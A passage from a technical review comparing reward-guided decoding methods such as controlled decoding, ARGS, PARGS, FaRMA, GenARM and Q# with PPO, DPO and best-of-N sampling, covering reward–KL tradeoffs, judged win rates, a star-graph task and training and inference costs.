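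Papers that report KL divergence may measure it for some methods and only bound it for others. Mudgal and colleagues measured it for PPO, DPO and token-by-token guidance, but used upper bounds for best-of-K (their name for best-of-N) and blockwise guidance. Because an upper bound is never below the actual KL, any lead those two methods show over a trained policy on a reward–KL plot is at least as large as it appears.

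Greedy decoding always gives the same response to a prompt, so its KL divergence from the reference model is very large. If the reference model gives a typical token a probability of 0.6, the divergence is about 65 nats over 128 tokens, compared with less than 6 for best-of-1,000. Greedy decoding can also raise the reward without guidance. In the main ARGS test, the unguided model scored 0.25 points higher with greedy decoding than with top-k sampling.

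The choice of scorer also affects the comparison. Guided decoding has an advantage when the reward model that guided it also scores the outputs, and so does PPO if it trained on that model. DPO doesn't have this advantage, because it never uses the reward model.

### Reward–KL curves for controlled decoding

Using PaLM 2-XXS, Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding with best-of-K and with policies trained by PPO, DPO and IPO. IPO is a variant of DPO with extra regularization to reduce some of DPO's degenerate behaviour. To make the comparison fairer, they trained DPO and IPO on fresh pairs of responses from the current policy, ranked by the same reward that the other methods used. For each method, they varied a setting that controls drift, such as the guidance strength, the KL penalty or K, and plotted the results as a curve.

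The first reward was the logarithm of response length, which can be computed exactly, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect the results. Best-of-K and blockwise CD-Q had the best curves of reward against KL divergence. Token-by-token guidance came next, ahead of DPO and IPO, and best-of-K also beat PPO. No policy can lie above the tilted optimum's curve, so the trained policies must have been some distance below it.

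On this task, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50 while generating only about an eighth as many tokens. The KL divergences can match because choosing the best of six adds at most 0.96 nats per block, so three blocks can add as much as 2.88 nats, close to the 2.93 nats of best-of-50.

The second reward was for helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged how often each method's response beat the unguided model's. Token-by-token guidance was little better than the trained policies. Blockwise guidance did much better than PPO and IPO but did not match best-of-K. This is probably because best-of-K ranks finished responses with the reward model itself, while blockwise guidance relies on the less accurate prefix scorer. The order was the same for summaries of Reddit posts, where blockwise CD-Q beat IPO and best-of-K beat both.

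Guidance can also be applied to a trained policy. Mudgal and colleagues used the CD-Q scorer to guide a DPO model without retraining the scorer. With K = 8, this combination had about the same win rate and reported KL divergence as blockwise guidance of the original model with K = 32. At higher KL divergences, it did slightly better than blockwise guidance alone.

The reported divergence of about 5 nats for this combination is the sum of two parts, 2.5 nats from DPO training and 2.5 from guidance. KL divergences don't add up this way in general. The exact formula, with π_D as the DPO model, is

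KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_D) + E_π[ log(π_D/π_ref) ]

The last term is an average over the guided responses, not the DPO model's own. If guidance favours the same responses that DPO made more likely, this term is larger than the DPO model's divergence. For example, if we tilt the three-response model at β = 1 and then tilt the result again by the same amount, the two steps have divergences of 0.25 and 0.28 nats. These sum to 0.53, but the final policy is 1.11 nats from the reference model. The combination may therefore have drifted further than its curve shows, although the upper bound used for the guidance part can overstate the drift.

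When a guided method generates K candidates, a fairer test lets the trained policy generate K responses too. Mudgal and colleagues did this with K = 4, 8 and 16, choosing the best of the DPO model's K responses. On the length task, blockwise CD-Q had the better curve at every K, and its lead grew with K. They conclude that it is "strictly better than DPO" at equal throughput, but they ran this test only with the length reward, for which the scorer was accurate. On helpfulness and harmlessness, they sampled from the DPO model with K = 4 and found that choosing block by block did about as well as choosing among whole responses.

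### Rewards at unmatched KL divergence

The next table lists the main numerical comparisons. Compute is relative to one unguided response from the same model, so a trained policy has a value of 1. A dash means the comparison has no reported figure.

| Guided method | Model and measure | Guided | Trained policy | Best-of-N | KL, nats | Cost of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled decoding, blocks, K = 6 | PaLM 2-XXS, length | Equal to best-of-50 | Lower | N = 50 | About 2.9 for both (bounds) | About 6 |
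| ARGS | OPT-1.3b, reward | 5.98 | PPO 5.88, DPO 5.65 | – | – | 1.9 (on OPT-2.7b) |
| PARGS | GPT-2-large, Reddit reward | 2.36 | PPO 2.41, DPO 0.81 | 2.2 (N = 10) | – | 5.3 |
| PARGS | Llama-2-7b, HH-RLHF reward | −0.88 | DPO −0.79 | 0.17 (N = 10) | – | 1.5 |
| PARGS | Zephyr-7B, UltraFeedback reward | 0.21 | DPO −0.57 | 1.15 (N = 10) | – | – |
| FaRMA | Llama-3.2-1B, Reddit reward | 2.05 | PPO 2.05, DPO 2.08 | – | – | 2.5 |
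| FaRMA | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF reward | 1.80 | PPO 1.92, DPO 1.73 | – | – | 2.5 |
| FaRMA | Zephyr-7B, UltraFeedback reward | −1.20 | DPO −1.22 | – | – | 2.2 |
| GenARM | LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 wins | 48.0% | DPO 45.1% | – | – | About 2 |
| Q# | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K accuracy | 78.4% | – | 85.9% (N = 8) | 2.65; best-of-8 at most 1.20 | One 1B pass per token |
| Q# | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH accuracy | 46.7% | – | 54.0% (N = 8) | 8.69; best-of-8 at most 1.20 | One 1B pass per token |

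Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with PPO and DPO models they trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit-style prompts. ARGS, using greedy selection, scored 0.10 points higher than PPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead implies that people would prefer the ARGS response 52.5% of the time. Because the lead is so small, and because they used the same reward model to guide ARGS, train PPO and score the results, the comparison shows at most that ARGS and PPO reached similar scores.

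The trained models in this test also seem weak. The diversity score multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct within a response. It was 0.322 for ARGS, 0.247 for PPO and 0.096 for DPO, which suggests that more than half of the DPO model's word sequences were repeats. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as PPO in 72.33% of comparisons, far more than expected from the difference in reward. PPO's responses were also much less similar to their prompts than those of ARGS (0.264 against 0.390), so they may have lost coherence.

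PARGS and FaRMA provide better evidence because a separate reward model scored their output. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, FaRMA's average reward was close to that of the trained policies on all three tasks. However, each average on HH-RLHF covers only 50 responses. If we treat the averages as independent, a difference of up to about 0.55 points between FaRMA and PPO could be due to chance, while PPO's entire gain over the unguided model was 0.74. The test can therefore rule out a very large gap between FaRMA and PPO, but can't show that they perform equally well.

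The comparison also depends on how strong the trained policies are. On UltraFeedback, the DPO model in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* scored −0.57, below the unguided model's −0.18, so beating DPO there is weak evidence for guided decoding. On Reddit summaries, DPO scored 0.81 and PPO 2.41 with the same starting model. Rashid and colleagues trained their PPO models on only 10,000 sampled responses, whereas PPO in Anthropic's 2022 experiment was still improving substantially after 100,000.

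*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* also shows that methods with similar average reward can differ widely in judged quality. On HH-RLHF, PARGS and DPO differed by only 0.09 points in average reward, but GPT-4 preferred the DPO response in 59% of comparisons and the PARGS response in 27%. The reward model that guided PARGS on this task was about a twentieth the size of the language model. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to DPO by 65% to 28%, and human judges also favoured PARGS. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to PPO by 56% to 44%.

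Best-of-10 did better than PARGS on two of these three tasks, according to both the reward model and GPT-4, which preferred it by 53% to 36% on HH-RLHF and by 52% to 29% on UltraFeedback. On Reddit summaries, PARGS had a slightly higher reward and won 55% of GPT-4's comparisons. Guidance also took more compute on that task, about half as much as drawing ten responses, because the reward model was large relative to GPT-2-large. On HH-RLHF, where best-of-10 did clearly better, PARGS took about a seventh as much compute as best-of-10.

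None of these papers compares methods at a fixed KL divergence, but the variety of the responses gives some indication of drift from the reference model. Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses to each HH-RLHF prompt and used ROUGE-L, which is 1 for identical texts, to measure how much they overlapped. The overlap was 0.29 for the unguided model, 0.24 for FaRMA, 0.34 for DPO, 0.42 for PPO and 0.86 for CARDS. CARDS and PPO had the same average reward, 1.92, but CARDS gave nearly the same answer every time, so it must have lost most of the reference model's variety. A plot of reward against KL divergence would probably have shown this. FaRMA's low overlap is a better sign, although a policy can also produce varied responses that are all far from what the reference model would write.

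### Judged comparisons with DPO

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each of four guided methods with the same DPO model on 300 HH-RLHF prompts. All of them started from LLaMA-7B.

| Method compared with DPO | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.44% | 4.89% | 70.67% |
| Transfer Q* | 31.00% | 5.44% | 63.56% |
| CARDS | 37.89% | 8.11% | 54.00% |
| GenARM | 48.00% | 6.89% | 45.11% |

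GenARM was about level with DPO. Its 2.9-point lead is smaller than the standard error of about 5.6 points for 300 prompts. ARGS clearly lost to DPO, although it had scored higher than DPO in Khanov and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models, prompts and scorers, and the earlier test scored responses with the same reward model that had guided ARGS.

The result for Transfer Q* also conflicts with the original paper's. Chakraborty and colleagues found that it won or tied against DPO in 70.67% of comparisons with Zephyr-7B, 77.34% with Pythia-6.9B and 70.00% with Starling-7B. In Xu and colleagues' test, the figure was 36.4%. The shortened completions in the later test probably explain part of the difference.

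Even the original figures show only that extra computation can improve a trained policy, not that guidance can replace training, because Transfer Q* samples its tokens from the DPO model and then applies the reward again. The relevant alternative is to spend the same computation on choosing among the DPO model's own responses. Transfer Q* generates about 81,000 tokens for one 128-token response, enough for more than 600 complete responses, but the paper does not compare it with best-of-600 from the DPO model.

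GenARM's results on the three Tulu 2 models are stronger evidence for guidance, because GenARM was compared with the DPO versions that the models' own developers had trained. On AlpacaEval 2, GenARM beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B, but DPO was ahead at 70B. Correcting for response length did not change the order, so longer answers do not explain GenARM's results.

GenARM also beat best-of-16 at all three sizes and needed about a sixteenth as much computation from the large model. This does not show that GenARM improves more for the same KL divergence, because best-of-16 can't move more than 1.84 nats from the reference model and GenARM has no such limit. The two methods also used different reward models, though both had 7B parameters and were trained on UltraFeedback.

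Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with policies trained by reinforcement learning for particular balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged responses to 500 prompts, and GenARM achieved a similar range of tradeoffs on Alpaca-7B.

*Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARWIN, which uses a reward model to guide a search through possible responses. DARWIN outperformed best-of-N and ARGS on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and performed about as well as preference-tuned models on both. It searches for high-reward responses instead of sampling from the tilted optimum, so these scores measure answer quality but not how well DARWIN solves the KL-regularized objective.

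### A task on which policy training fails

Trained policies are approximations too, and on one artificial task they fail almost completely. The task uses a star graph, which has d paths spreading from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the central node and the end node of one path, and has to write the nodes along that path. Models that learn this task by next-token prediction learn the shortcut of choosing the first node at random and following its path to the end, so they succeed only 1/d of the time.

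Zhou and colleagues tested whether further training could remove the shortcut. Neither REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes high-reward responses more likely, nor RPO, a variant of DPO, exceeded an accuracy of 1/d. DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it lowered the probability of both the correct and the incorrect paths. Q# and controlled decoding both guided the frozen model to nearly perfect accuracy.

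The optimum that training missed was close to the reference model. With five paths, the reference model is right 20% of the time. At β = 0.1, the tilted optimum would be right 99.98% of the time, with a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats from the reference. Training failed because it could not change the network in the required way, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of making a transformer unlearn the shortcut.

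Controlled decoding does equally well because the result is almost certain once the model has chosen the first node. The expected value is then close to 0 or 1 and nearly equals the soft value. The task can therefore show an advantage of guided decoding over policy training, but not of exact guidance over guidance by expected reward. It is also unusual, and was chosen because next-token prediction was known to fail on it. Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiments include no trained policy, so they don't show whether Q# has a similar advantage on ordinary problems.

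### One guided response or eight unguided ones

Zhou and colleagues also used the Q# network to score complete responses. The network estimates the probability that each finished answer is correct, and best-of-8 returns the answer with the highest estimate. This allows a comparison of guidance and selection using the same scorer.

| Method | GSM8K, unguided | GSM8K, guided | MATH, unguided | MATH, guided |
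|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 69.1% | 78.4% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| Best-of-8 by Q# score | 85.9% | 86.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Most common of eight answers | 85.8% | 88.1% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Eight answers, votes weighted by score | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.2% | 60.6% |

Best-of-8, which picks the highest-scoring of eight unguided responses, was more accurate than generating one guided response, by 7.5 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on MATH. It also stayed closer to the reference model. Its KL divergence from the distribution it samples is at most 1.20 nats, whatever the scorer, while the guided policy's reported divergence is 2.65 on GSM8K and 8.69 on MATH.

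Best-of-8 also scores higher than guided decoding on the KL-regularized objective that Q# was designed to optimize. At β = 0.1 on GSM8K, best-of-8 scores at least 0.859 − 0.120 = 0.739, compared with 0.519 for one guided response and 0.691 for the unguided model. On MATH, best-of-8 scores at least 0.420, slightly below the unguided model's 0.439, while the guided policy scores −0.402. These figures assume that the paper reports divergence in nats. They suggest that the scorer helps more when it is used to score complete answers than when it is used to adjust hundreds of separate token choices, each of which can add to the divergence.

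However, best-of-8 has to generate eight responses, so the comparison does not use equal compute. A developer who can generate only one response per question would do better with guidance. With eight responses, guidance adds almost nothing to best-of-8 and two to three points to simple voting, so its benefit overlaps with that of drawing more samples. With the larger Llama 3 70B, guidance from the 1B scorer slightly improved single responses on MATH, but the gain disappeared under voting, where accuracy was 55.5% with guidance and 55.6% without. Zhou and colleagues suggest that guidance made answers to hard problems more diverse but produced correct answers less consistently on easy ones.

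The language models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and none were trained to produce the long chains of reasoning that later models use. For those later models, guidance may work better as an addition to training, which is how *KARL* (2026) uses it.

### Cost per response and cost of training

Training a policy takes a lot of compute once but adds none to each response. Guidance adds compute to every response, and most methods also require training a scorer. Rashid and colleagues argue that scorers take less compute to train, because PPO runs two additional models during training and DPO runs one. Their training times do not support this for FaRMA. The next table multiplies each training time by the number of GPUs.

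| Task | FaRMA scorer | ARGS reward model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 280 (A40) | 360 (A40) | 150 (A40) | 106 (A100) |
| HH-RLHF | 440 (A40) | 516 (A40) | 152 (A40) | 116 (A100) |
| UltraFeedback | 356 (A100) | 512 (A100) | 223 (A100) | – |

Training the FaRMA scorer took 1.6 to 2.9 times as many GPU-minutes as training the DPO model on the same type of GPU, partly because DPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest frozen. PPO also needs a reward model, and the training time reported for PPO doesn't include training that model.

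Generation adds to the difference, because FaRMA took about 1.8 seconds longer than the DPO model for each Reddit summary and about 7.2 seconds longer for each UltraFeedback response. If generation uses one GPU of the type that trained the DPO model, the extra time exceeds the DPO training time after about 5,000 summaries or 1,900 UltraFeedback responses. These counts exclude the time needed to train the scorer. Generating many responses at once would change them, but a popular service would still reach that point quickly.

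Guided decoding compares more favorably with training when the language model is much larger than the scorer. GenARM's 7B reward model roughly doubles the decoding computation for a 7B language model but adds only about a tenth for a 70B one. Training the 7B scorer also takes far less memory and computation than training the 70B model. Q# has a similar advantage because its 1B scorer has less than 2% as many weights as a 70B model, although it processes 20 candidate tokens at each step.

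Guidance can also save money when a developer needs many versions of a policy. Offering users ten balances between helpfulness and harmlessness would require ten reinforcement learning runs, whereas GenARM would need only two reward models. Best-of-N needs no new training if a reward model already exists, and it can generate its N responses in parallel. But it multiplies the language model's computation by N, and the user sees nothing until all N responses are complete.
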